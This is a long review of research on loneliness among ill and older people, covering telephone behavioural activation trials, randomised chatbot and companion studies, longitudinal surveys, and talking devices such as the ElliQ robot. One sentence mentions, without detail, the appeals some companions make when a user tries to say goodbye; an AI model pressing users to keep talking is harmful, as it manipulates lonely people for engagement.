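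In BASIL+, trained support workers helped people resume activities they valued or find substitutes for those that illness or the pandemic had ruled out. Arthritis affected 43% of participants, and 19% reported chronic pain. After three months, the treated group was less depressed than the control group (standardised mean difference, or SMD, −0.39). Emotional loneliness, the lack of a close bond, was also slightly lower, by 0.37 points on a six-point scale (an SMD of about 0.2). Social loneliness, the lack of a wider circle, and the size of people's social networks did not change.

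National Health Executive's *Telehealth can prevent depression and loneliness major study results show* reported a 21% drop in emotional loneliness, which is the treated group's change from 3.3 at the start to 2.6 at the end. The control group, which received no calls, fell by 14%. The treated group also lost more people, with 24% missing at three months compared with 11% of the controls. An earlier pilot with 96 people found a difference in loneliness of −0.39 points after a year (Littlewood, McMillan and colleagues, 2022, *Can we mitigate the psychological impacts of social isolation using behavioural activation?*). Its confidence interval of −1.43 to 0.65 includes both a useful benefit and a small harm, so it is unclear whether any benefit lasts that long.

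Kahlon and colleagues gave 16 callers, aged 17 to 23, about two hours of preparation. The callers were to learn from the people they rang by asking about whatever those people brought up. After the first week, participants chose how often they wanted calls, and 58% kept all five a week. On one scale, loneliness fell from 6.5 to 5.2 in the group that received calls and from 6.5 to 6.3 in the group that didn't, a standardized mean difference of 0.48. Anxiety and depression also fell with the calls. A second loneliness scale showed no clear difference between the groups. The last measurement was taken as the calls ended, so nobody knows whether the relief lasted.

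A sympathetic listener seems to help people who would otherwise get no calls. HEAL-HOA tested whether planning activities, as in behavioural activation, adds anything to friendly conversation. Its callers were lonely volunteers aged 50 to 70, each with 12 hours of training in behavioural activation, mindfulness or befriending. The befriending callers chatted about the weather, television and the news. After three months, the behavioural activation group was less lonely than the befriended group on one of two scales. Kwok and colleagues report a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 0.45, but dividing the two-point gap by the spread of scores at the start, about 7.5, gives only 0.26. By 12 months the SMD was 0.11.

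Even that small difference is uncertain, because 61% of participants had dropped out by then and because it disappeared when Tang and colleagues looked only at people who had followed the programme. They also report an SMD of 0.35 among participants who improved by a meaningful amount. But selecting people because they improved undoes the random assignment, so this larger figure is weak evidence of what activation does for a typical person. All the groups became less lonely over the year, probably partly because Hong Kong lifted its pandemic restrictions.

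Other trials support both planned activity and simple companionship. *Affective Neuroscience of Loneliness* describes one in which behavioural activation by video reduced loneliness among homebound older adults more than weekly social video calls did. Kwok and colleagues give a standardised mean difference of 0.5 for that comparison. *Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation Through the HELPeN Telephone-Call Program* reports a moderate to large benefit from calls in which nursing students mainly offered companionship. Listening probably accounts for much of the early relief, and planning activities may add a modest amount for some months.

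### Helping someone take a small step

These results favour a companion that listens first and then helps its user plan a small step towards other people or a worthwhile activity. In software, unlike in a four-week course of calls, planning also reduces the risk that the user will confide only in the companion. Helping them arrange a call to a sister, for example, gives them a chance to confide in her as well.

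The HEAL-HOA callers followed a fixed order in which they explained how activity affects mood, asked which parts of life mattered most to the person, chose a goal with them, picked an activity that served it and discussed what might get in the way. The activities can be very small. In Newbronner, Bosanquet and colleagues' *Process evaluation of the BASIL+ trial* (2025), which draws on 42 interviews, a woman whose husband had always done everything at home was proud of putting together a shoe rack. A man started bowling in the park with an elderly neighbour and then brought in others. Another participant became more open with his daughter after practising with the support worker. Some people ignored the suggestions. One person who had always rushed to finish every chore benefited from doing less.

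Suppose a woman of 74 with heart failure and arthritis, who has not left her flat since April, tells her AI companion that nobody rings any more. The companion might say that this sounds hard and ask who used to ring, which would lead her further than a kind reply like "You can always talk to me." She mentions Jean, from her old choir, and adds that Jean must be sick of hearing about her legs. The companion can't know whether that is true, so it should not assure her that it isn't, but it can ask what happened last time. She says that Jean rang in August and she was too worn out to answer. The companion could then ask whether Jean might have decided to leave her in peace.

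The woman and the companion agree that she will text Jean on Thursday after lunch, her best time of day, to ask what the choir is singing this winter. The companion asks what she will do if Jean doesn't answer. She decides to play a recording of an old concert that afternoon, so the day has something good in it whether or not Jean replies. On Friday the companion asks how it went. If she never sent the text, it asks what got in the way and helps her find something easier. If she only wants to grumble that night, it listens and doesn't bring up Jean.

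The text to Jean is an activity, but it also lets the woman test a gloomy prediction with little risk. It therefore combines behavioural activation with work on expectations. The HEAL-HOA callers also combined them, by trying to change the thoughts that kept people inactive. This overlap makes it hard to tell from the trials which of the two helps.

### Abusive relatives and exhausting visits

The same habit could do harm if the woman's only regular contact were a son who shouts at her and takes her money. She would be right to expect him to treat her badly, and a companion that coaxed her into ringing him would be helping him at her expense. Such cases may not be rare among lonely people. Many of the BASIL+ participants whom Newbronner and colleagues interviewed attributed their loneliness to bereavement or to trouble with a partner or grown-up child.

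A companion should therefore find out how someone treats the user before suggesting that the user contact them. It could ask, "How do you usually feel after he's been?" If the answer is fear, it should suggest contacting someone else, such as a neighbour, a nurse or a domestic abuse helpline. Before leaving a plan on the screen, it should also ask whether anyone else reads the user's messages. Kahlon and colleagues' callers could report such problems to the meals charity. They passed on 34 concerns about things like safety, food and money, and the charity's staff then rang the participant. One case was serious enough for the charity to involve state services.

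Some people welcome contact but find the effort too much. In ME/CFS, an illness in which exertion can make symptoms worse for days, an hour with a close friend may leave someone in a dark room for two days. Behavioural activation assumes that a rewarding activity leaves people better able to do the next one, which can be false in ME/CFS. A user who feels cheerful on the evening of a visit may get worse later, so the companion should ask again two days afterwards. It could help the user plan a ten-minute visit with an agreed end, or exchange voice messages that nobody has to answer the same day. Someone with very little energy may reasonably use it for washing and eating, and a companion should accept that without treating it as avoidance.

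The trials offer little guidance on the sickest people. BASIL+ excluded anyone in the palliative phase of an illness, and Kahlon and colleagues excluded people in hospice programmes.

### What may not carry over to software

Some of what the callers did looks easy for a program to copy. Behavioural activation is structured enough for volunteers to learn in 12 hours, and a program can keep a diary, store a plan and ask about it on the right day. BASIL+ participants also liked talking to someone outside the family who was unlikely to judge them, which is one of the things people say they like about chatbots.

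It is less clear whether a call would still be comforting if a chatbot made it. Someone who answers a volunteer's call knows that the volunteer has given up half an hour for them. The callers in Texas rang to learn from older people, which gave those people something to offer, but a chatbot that asked the same questions would not need the answers. A chatbot's reminders may also be less effective, since a person who has promised a support worker to sort out the shed may do it partly to avoid letting her down.

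Support workers could also arrange practical help. Newbronner and colleagues describe one who spoke to a man's GP, who then recognised and treated his depression. Another arranged for an occupational therapist to visit a woman with poor sight who kept dropping her tablets. A chatbot that only talks might have discussed her frustration for weeks without getting her this help. To match this part of the programme, a company would have to connect its companion to services with human staff and get the user's consent each time it contacted them.

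The calls also stopped after a month or two, while people may use a companion AI for years. That gives it more chances to help with a plan that failed the first time, but also more time to replace other people. None of the three trials can show which effect would be larger.

By three months, HEAL-HOA had lost 51% of its activation group and 38% of its befriending group. A pleasant chat takes less effort than planning, and a sick person may well prefer it on a bad day. The dropout figures suggest that a company that judges its companion by how many users come back would have a commercial reason to leave the planning out.

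## What chatbots do to loneliness over days and months

Telephone calls from volunteers can make ill and housebound people less lonely for some weeks. Whether a chatbot can do this too depends partly on when researchers measure loneliness. Researchers have reported that people may feel less lonely at the end of a conversation, no less lonely after two weeks of daily conversations, and lonelier after a year of turning to the chatbot more often. These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons over different periods.

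### A single conversation

The best evidence that a chatbot can relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a set of five studies that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. In one experiment, adults rated how lonely they felt before and after a session of talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching YouTube videos or doing nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the other person did, and more than the videos. But the other person was a stranger, so a companion may still relieve loneliness much less than a friend would. People underestimated how much the companion would help them.

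In a working paper with the same title, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) also compared a caring companion with an unempathetic assistant and a crude chatbot limited to basic tasks. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, the crude chatbot had no effect on loneliness and the assistant reduced it a little. The largest drop followed a 15-minute conversation with the companion, which was helpful, empathetic, friendly and upbeat. The researchers attribute most of the difference to "feeling heard", the sense that a listener takes in what one says with attention, empathy and respect. This is one of the few experiments to randomise a companion's disposition, but it changed empathy, friendliness and cheerfulness together, and someone in pain might well want empathy without cheerfulness.

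Another study measured loneliness only afterwards, to make it harder for participants to guess what answer the researchers wanted. Those who used the companion still reported less loneliness than the comparison groups. A comparison with journaling suggested that putting feelings into words does not explain all the relief.

In a further study, people talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness fell after each conversation, but De Freitas (2026) notes in a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, that the benefit did not build up across sessions. For example, a woman's loneliness might fall from 50 to 44 on an imaginary scale each evening and be back near 50 the following afternoon. Sasin adds in a business school's summary, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, that the loneliest people gained most, though they also had the most room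 to improve.

Relief that wears off by the next day can still be worth having, just as a heat pack can help with arthritis without curing it.

### Two weeks with a stranger, a chatbot or a journal

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether two weeks of daily conversations reduce loneliness. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another new student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Loneliness fell by about 9% in that group and about 2% in each of the other two, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

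Students did feel less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, which fits the finding that a single session helps. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners. But students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards a fellow student, and Li suspects that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it.

The trial cannot confirm that explanation, because a fellow student differs from a chatbot in several ways. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before texting. A fellow student can also suggest lunch or a study group, and a third of the human group swapped contact details at the end. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The trial is therefore better evidence about which texting partner to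 offer a new student than about why that partner works.

This result may not hold for people who are ill. Most of the students were hardly lonely at the start, so neither partner had much loneliness to relieve. They also lived among hundreds of possible friends, and Dunn thinks AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people. But the programme that worked took little effort. Pairs exchanged eight to ten messages a day, which two housebound people could do from bed. A hospital or patient group could introduce them, though the trial didn't test this.

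### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested a commercial companion for slightly longer. They assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and on average they did their assigned activity more than six days a week.

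Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ clearly in loneliness, social health or relationships. Those who talked to Replika reported more desire for company and support than the others after one and two weeks, but not after three. The chatbot may have made people more interested in company, or it may have left them wanting something it did not provide.

A trial of this size would usually miss an SMD below about 0.45. The result therefore makes a large effect unlikely, but a modest benefit or harm is still possible. The student trial had slightly larger groups, so the same caution applies to its comparison between Sam and the journal.

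Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants how far the chatbot seemed to have feelings, intentions and consciousness. Those who saw it as more humanlike were much more likely to think it had improved their dealings with family and friends, yet their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health were no better or worse. Users may believe a companion has helped their friendships when little has changed, so a company cannot treat customer satisfaction as evidence that its product helps people socially.

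### A month of personal conversations

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a much larger French trial, which asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other group carried on as usual. The first group ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the number of participants at 12,365 and reports that the first group also spent less time with friends and family. People in that group still rated the conversations as pleasant.

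*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan for the trial, set out two pairs of opposing predictions. Daily conversations with an AI might help people make sense of their worries, or might encourage rumination (going over a problem without getting closer to solving it). Talking to an AI might also help people repair their relationships, or it might replace time with others and strengthen grievances by taking the user's side. The results fit the second prediction in each pair, but the researchers did not see the conversations, so they cannot tell whether the AI took people's side.

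The design also doesn't show how much of the harm came from the AI. People who have to discuss their feelings and concerns every day for a month might brood more, whether they use a chatbot or a notebook. The Canadian trial included a journal group for this reason, but the French trial did not. Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own compliance. Many may not have wanted such conversations, whereas people who choose a companion presumably expect to like it.

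The researchers calculated that a trial this large could detect a very small difference, about 0.06 standard deviations, even if only 8,000 people finished. This helps reconcile the French result with those of the two smaller trials, which could not have detected so slight a harm. It also means the harm could be real and still make little difference to most people.

Some results are more favourable. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students who received nothing, and felt more connected to their university. ICT&health mentions South Korean research in which students who used a social chatbot several times a week for four weeks became 15% less lonely on average. A purpose-built companion may do more good than a general chatbot whose users are told to talk about themselves, though the six-week study did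 not compare its companion with any other activity.

### Voice, text and topic

The way a person talks to a chatbot may affect whether it helps. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, with 981 adults whose average age was 40. The team came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and the researchers randomly assigned two things.

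The study divided participants into nine groups by combining three forms of conversation with three kinds of topic. Participants either typed, spoke to a neutral voice with a professional manner, or spoke to an engaging voice that was more expressive in tone and wording. Some could discuss whatever they liked, some received a personal prompt each day (for instance, to reflect on what they were most grateful for), and some received an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology.

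The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who spoke to ChatGPT were slightly less lonely and less dependent afterward than people who typed, but that the advantage faded with heavier use. Personal conversations seemed to make people slightly lonelier but less dependent. These differences in loneliness were a few hundredths of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of either speaking rather than typing or the topic of conversation. Some later accounts, including AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, still describe voice as beneficial in moderation.

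There was good reason to doubt the earlier results, because the analysis adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot, and the form of conversation itself affected that. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people who typed. Among people who used the chatbot for six minutes a day, the adjusted analysis therefore compares unusually keen typists with ordinary speakers, which partly undoes the random assignment.

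The revised result is mildly reassuring for people whose hands hurt too much to type, since it gives no sign that speaking to a chatbot is worse for loneliness than typing. But the average participant used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, so the trial cannot show how a warm voice affects someone who listens to it for hours a day.

The trial also cannot show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall, because every group used it. Across the whole trial, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

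The finding that remained after revision is that people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier by the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for their scores at the start. But the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so the trial gives no causal evidence about its effects. Each person decided how long to keep talking beyond the five minutes, and someone having a bad month may have talked longer because of it. Fang herself raised with AI Frontiers the question of whether loneliness was increasing use or use was increasing loneliness.

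### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also test a chatbot's effects by taking it away from people who already use it. In the experiment with 625 ChatGPT users, Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 AI services in participants' browsers and checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages from other devices. People who gave up AI for 14 days became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, than those who gave it up for one day. This is about a fifth of the effect of the volunteers' telephone calls in Texas. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap was 0.16, although only 442 people were still answering.

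The two-week group's lead in daily socialising grew over time, but their general mood did not improve. Of those who commented on changes in their social lives, 42% reported little or none. About 8% said they had gone to a person for help they would normally have sought from an AI, for example by asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas.

The study has some limitations. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, so those who relied on it most may have stayed away. Participants knew how long they were supposed to abstain, and might have expected a break from AI to make them more sociable. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), though an analysis that corrected for this gave similar results.

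The experiment shows little about companionship, because only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of participants had never used AI socially. Losing a tool that suggests recipes is very different from losing a confidant. The experiment doesn't show whether someone who talks to a companion every night is more likely to be distressed without it for weeks or to ring an old friend.

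It does suggest that small requests for help keep people in touch. This could matter a good deal in illness, which creates many such requests. A woman with arthritis who asks a chatbot how to fill in a benefits form does not ring her sister about it, so her sister does not hear about her week. She may prefer it that way if she feels she already asks too much of her sister. A chatbot could help with the form and still suggest that she tell her sister when the money comes through.

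### When lonely people choose chatbots

All of these trials ended within about a month, apart from short follow-ups. For longer periods, researchers mostly have to observe what people choose to do, which makes cause and effect much harder to separate. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is an example of this difficulty. It is a Stanford survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

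People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had well-being scores about half a standard deviation lower than people who used it for other reasons. The gap was wider among intensive users. Yet across all users, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being.

The gap was also wider among people who disclosed more about themselves to the chatbot. Among 237 Character.AI users who donated their chats, about 80% of sessions involved emotional or social support, including talk of health worries. But people in trouble have more to disclose. A man whose cancer has just come back will have both low well-being and a lot to say. The two trials that randomised personal conversation had mixed results on whether disclosure does harm. The French researchers found harm compared with carrying on as usual, while Fang's team found no clear difference between personal and impersonal topics.

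People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, and they disclosed more. They also had lower well-being, as people with few friends usually do. The researchers found no evidence that using a chatbot for companionship reduced or increased this disadvantage. Stanford HAI's headline about the study warned that companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users, which is a stronger claim than a single survey can support.

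A harmless chatbot can look harmful if lonely people are more likely to use it. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and 30% of them start using a companion chatbot, compared with 5% of the other 800. The chatbot then has 60 lonely users and 40 who are not lonely. Even if it has had no effect on anybody, a survey would find that 60% of users are lonely, compared with about 16% of non-users.

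If the product helps and a quarter of the lonely users stop being lonely, the survey would find that 45% of users are lonely. This is still nearly three times the rate among non-users, so a product that had reduced loneliness would appear to have caused much of it. Hospitals would look harmful by the same comparison, because people in them are far sicker than people elsewhere.

Illness adds another complication, because it can cause both loneliness and chatbot use. When a woman with lupus has a flare, she may cancel plans, feel lonely and talk to her chatbot more, all in the same week. Use and loneliness would then rise together in her records, even if neither caused the other.

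Random assignment rules out both problems. It is practical over a month but much harder over a year, because many people assigned to a companion would stop using it and some of those not assigned one would start using one on their own.

### Following people for a year

Without random assignment, researchers can at least check which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. They tested whether a rise in social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, and whether a rise in loneliness predicted more use.

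Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that chatbot use and emotional isolation, measured with a single question, were linked in both directions. People who increased their use felt more isolated four months later, and people who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not clearly make them feel less connected.

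Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. He advised against calling this a "spiral" because other things may have been changing in people's lives. Even if one change comes before another, something else may have caused both. A man whose multiple sclerosis is getting worse may start talking to a chatbot in spring, when he stops driving, and feel more isolated by autumn, when his colleagues have stopped visiting. His chatbot use would predict his isolation without having caused it. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

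The Stanford team surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship at the follow-up, and were disclosing more to them. A companion can therefore grow in importance for someone who never set out to find one, although people already inclined to seek companionship from chatbots may have used them more from the beginning.

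Chatbot use at the start had no direct link with well-being a year later, after the researchers controlled for earlier well-being and current use. The link was indirect. People who were still using chatbots heavily spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang's team interprets this as chatbots displacing in-person contact, but the effect through in-person contact was only about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers also asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they cannot show that it fell after chatbot use rose. People may turn to chatbots because they rarely see anyone.

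Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. People with lower well-being at the start were more likely to come back, and intensive users were less likely to. The team corrected statistically for such differences, but this can adjust only imperfectly for reasons the team did not measure.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses Reddit posts to approximate an experiment. The researchers matched people who used companions with similar people who didn't, then compared how each group's writing changed over time (difference-in-differences). If both groups would have changed in the same way without companions, any extra change among users is the companion's effect. Users began to express more emotion and grief and write more about other people, but they also wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching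 can only account for what appears in posts, so a diagnosis that someone never mentioned online could have led them both to use a companion and to write more darkly.

### What researchers randomised

The experiments settled some matters by chance and left others to the participants, and only the first kind can show cause and effect.

| Experiment | Decided at random | Decided by participants |
|---|---|---|
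| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Companion or another activity; how helpful and caring the chatbot was | What to talk about |
| Canadian student trial (UBC News) | Student, chatbot or journal | How much to confide; whether to stay in touch |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | What to talk about; how human Replika seemed |
| Fang and colleagues | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; type of topic | Minutes of use beyond the first five |
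| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversations or usual habits | Which AI to use; which worries to raise |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | Whom to see and ask for help instead |

Warmth is the only chatbot disposition in the table with a clear effect on loneliness, and that result comes from a single session. None of these experiments randomly varied whether a companion agreed with its user, reassured them, remembered them, or encouraged them to contact a friend. They also didn't test the appeals some companions make when a user tries to say goodbye.

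One smaller experiment suggests that such differences could matter. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. A patient could rehearse telling her manager that she needs shorter days, or telling her husband that his cheerfulness wears her out. Used like this, a chatbot leads to human contact, which the French participants had less of after a month of talking about themselves.

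None of the trials recruited people because they were ill. A sample of more than 12,000 French adults must include many people with a long-term illness, but the researchers planned to compare participants by loneliness, age, sex, remote working and relationship status, not by health. Results for patients could be better or worse than the average. Someone who already eats every dinner alone has no shared dinners to lose, so a companion may do them less social harm than it did the average participant. But they may also have more to brood about and fewer people to interrupt their brooding. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and calls the question urgent because companies are already offering companions to them.

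## Talking devices and robots for older people living alone

To use the chatbots in those trials, people had to open an app and start typing. An older person who lives alone may not do that on the days when tiredness, pain or low mood makes them most want company. Some companies therefore sell talking devices for the home that start conversations themselves. Research on these devices mostly involves people in their seventies and eighties, many of them with long-term illnesses, so the participants are more like patients than those in the student trials.

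### Devices that start the conversation

Proactive companionship means that a device starts conversations for the sake of company. A reminder also comes unprompted, but it concerns a scheduled task. "It's nine o'clock, time for your blood pressure tablet" is a reminder, while "How did you sleep?" is proactive companionship. An ordinary smart speaker that gives the weather forecast when asked does neither. *A Multimodal Conversational Chatbot for Emotional Support and Daily Assistance* (Parra-Cabrera, Rodríguez-Fariñas and colleagues, 2026) describes UjaBienestar, a Spanish chatbot tried out with ten people. The chatbot combines reminders with sympathetic replies, but it runs on a web page that the user has to open.

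ElliQ, a tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, does all three. It is about the size of a small table lamp, has no face and comes with a touch screen. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, describe how it works:

1. A camera and microphone give the software signs of what is happening in the room.
2. The software weighs these against the time of day, the user's apparent mood and their reactions to earlier suggestions.
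3. When it settles on a moment, the top of the robot lights up and swivels towards the user. It asks a question or suggests something, such as a game, some music or a video call.
4. The user answers aloud, touches the screen or ignores it.
5. The software adds the reaction to its profile of the user, which affects what it suggests next and when.

*Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* points out that outsiders cannot tell how the robot learns because the company keeps the details secret. Broadbent and colleagues do explain that "trust" between user and robot can be gauged by the frequency, regularity, variety and depth of their interactions. Someone who had become dependent on the robot would also score highly on that measure.

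In AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, a 63-year-old user who takes ten medications says that her ElliQ robot asks how she slept and remembers her cat's name. She has exercised more and met new people since she got it. Fortune (2023) interviewed a widow who fell in her TV room. ElliQ heard her call out and dialled her neighbour, then her daughter. Responding to her call may have been the most useful thing the robot did for her, though it wasn't proactive companionship.

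ElliQ tries to start a conversation or activity several times a day, which surprised or annoyed some users. In other studies, older people have found proactive robots intrusive or patronising. Someone who falls asleep at ten in the morning after a night of pain needs an easy way to keep the device quiet until the afternoon. Users also need to be able to speak, hear and touch a screen, which some people cannot do after a stroke.

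### What is known about ElliQ's effects

Most of the published figures on ElliQ come from its maker, Intuition Robotics, or from organisations that distribute it. Broadbent and colleagues, some of whom worked for Intuition Robotics, surveyed 173 people who had used the robot for at least 30 days. 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when it was with them, and 56% that it helped them connect with other people. But another 105 users were approached and did not answer, and they had used the robot on fewer days. The robot itself asked the questions, and some users may have been reluctant to criticise it directly.

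The best-known figure comes from New York State's Office for the Aging, which has given ElliQ to more than 800 residents. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024) reports a 95% reduction in loneliness, and Newsday repeated this. According to Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026), however, the company's figure is that 95% of participants reported less loneliness. That could mean a much smaller improvement. If each of them dropped from 50 to 49 on a loneliness scale, average loneliness would fall by only about 2%. The New York sample had 107 people and, as far as the published accounts show, there was no comparison group.

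LeadingAge, an association of American care providers, reports that people in the New York programme interacted with ElliQ over 30 times a day, for a total of 23 minutes. The average exchange therefore lasted less than a minute. About half of the use was for companionship.

Independent evidence is scarce. *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* is the registry entry for a randomised trial by Baycrest, a Toronto centre for care and research on ageing. In the trial, 54 people aged 70 or over who lived alone either had ElliQ for eight weeks or joined a waiting list. The trial ended in July 2020, but the researchers do not appear to have published the results. *How AI can help alleviate loneliness and dementia in seniors* (Desai, 2026) reports the principal investigator, Allison Sekuler, saying that AI can supplement human company but is not a perfect substitute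 for it.

Broadbent told The Robot Report that the next step should be a trial that gives half the participants ElliQ and the other half something else. In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch began recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks. That study should show how people use the robot and why some don't want it, but its announcement doesn't mention a comparison group.

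### What 17 studies can and cannot show

*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 studies of talking devices for older people without cognitive impairment. Nine studies used robots, and eight used smart speakers, chatbots or on-screen characters. Participants' average age was 78. Ten studies had usable results for loneliness and nine for depression.

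Too few studies had a usable control group, so the researchers pooled the changes among people who received a device. They divided each average change by the spread of individual changes to get a standardised mean change. Loneliness improved by 0.350 (95% confidence interval 0.180 to 0.520) and depression by 0.464 (0.327 to 0.602).

These figures look like the standardised mean differences from randomised trials, but they also include the effects of everything else that happened to participants between the two measurements. In the imaginary trial of 200 lonely patients, the companion group's before-and-after change would be about 0.6, twice the companion's own effect of 0.3, because the waiting group improved too. Satake and colleagues' 0.350 could also shrink by half, or disappear, if all the studies had had control groups. They note that the few controlled trials found small differences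 between groups.

Depression also improved modestly, by an average of 1.3 points on a 15-point questionnaire. Satake and colleagues cite an estimate that a change of less than about two points in one person is hard to distinguish from measurement error. Average loneliness and depression did not worsen in any study, but they may have worsened for some participants. None of the studies used a validated measure of social isolation, so they cannot show whether people with a device saw more or less of their friends. Robots seemed to reduce loneliness more than other devices did (0.479 against 0.274), but the robot figure comes from four studies and its confidence interval extends from almost zero to 0.935.

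Only one of the 17 studies used a system built on a large language model, and Satake and colleagues left it out of the pooled figures because its report lacked the necessary averages. The two pooled results therefore come from an older generation of devices. Current companions hold much better conversations, which could make them more comforting and harder to give up.

### Companionship and human ties in Guangzhou

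Chen, Yang and Chang surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, for *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, published in November 2026. In the previous three months, 168 of them (39%) had used an AI system for company, to share their feelings or to seek reassurance. Most used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot app. The researchers recruited through health centres and community activities, so the percentage may not reflect older people across the city.

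The users had fewer human ties than the others but were less lonely. Chen and colleagues measured human connectedness with a scale from 0 to 30, based on how many relatives and friends a person is in touch with, can confide in and can ask for help. They measured loneliness on a scale from 3 to 9. After they adjusted for age, income, health, bereavement and other circumstances, the gap in loneliness was widest among people with the fewest ties:

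| Human connectedness | Loneliness, non-users | Loneliness, users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (lower quartile) | 6.67 | 5.06 | 1.61 |
| 16 (median) | 6.01 | 4.87 | 1.14 |
| 20 (upper quartile) | 5.35 | 4.68 | 0.67 |

In the model, the gap is 1.175 points at the average connectedness of 15.7 and narrows by 0.587 points for every five points of connectedness above that. This fits the idea that a chatbot helps most when people have few others to talk to. The rich-get-richer account would predict the opposite.

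But the survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show that chatbots made anyone less lonely. People whom a chatbot failed to comfort may have stopped using it more than three months before the survey, and so counted as non-users. Very lonely people may also be less inclined to try a new app. And people with many friends are usually not very lonely, which leaves less room for a gap between users and non-users. Only 67 participants lived alone, so the survey provides little evidence about them.

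Among the 168 users, loneliness was 0.75 points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. How often people used the chatbot had no clear link with loneliness once Chen and colleagues accounted for dependence. They wrote the four dependence questions themselves and have not yet validated them. As in other surveys of this kind, dependence could have led to loneliness or the other way round.

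### Human help behind the machine

Loneliness fell in two studies of people living alone, but in both studies the device also put its users in touch with other people.

Jones, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults*, gave Amazon smart speakers to 34 people with an average age of 77. For 12 weeks, participants were to spend at least half an hour a day on set activities. They greeted the speaker, asked it for jokes and riddles, meditated, listened to music and called people they already knew. On a scale from 1 to 4, average loneliness fell from 1.85 to 1.65. The median fall was 0.45 among the 16 people whose speaker had a screen and 0.15 among the 18 with an audio-only model.

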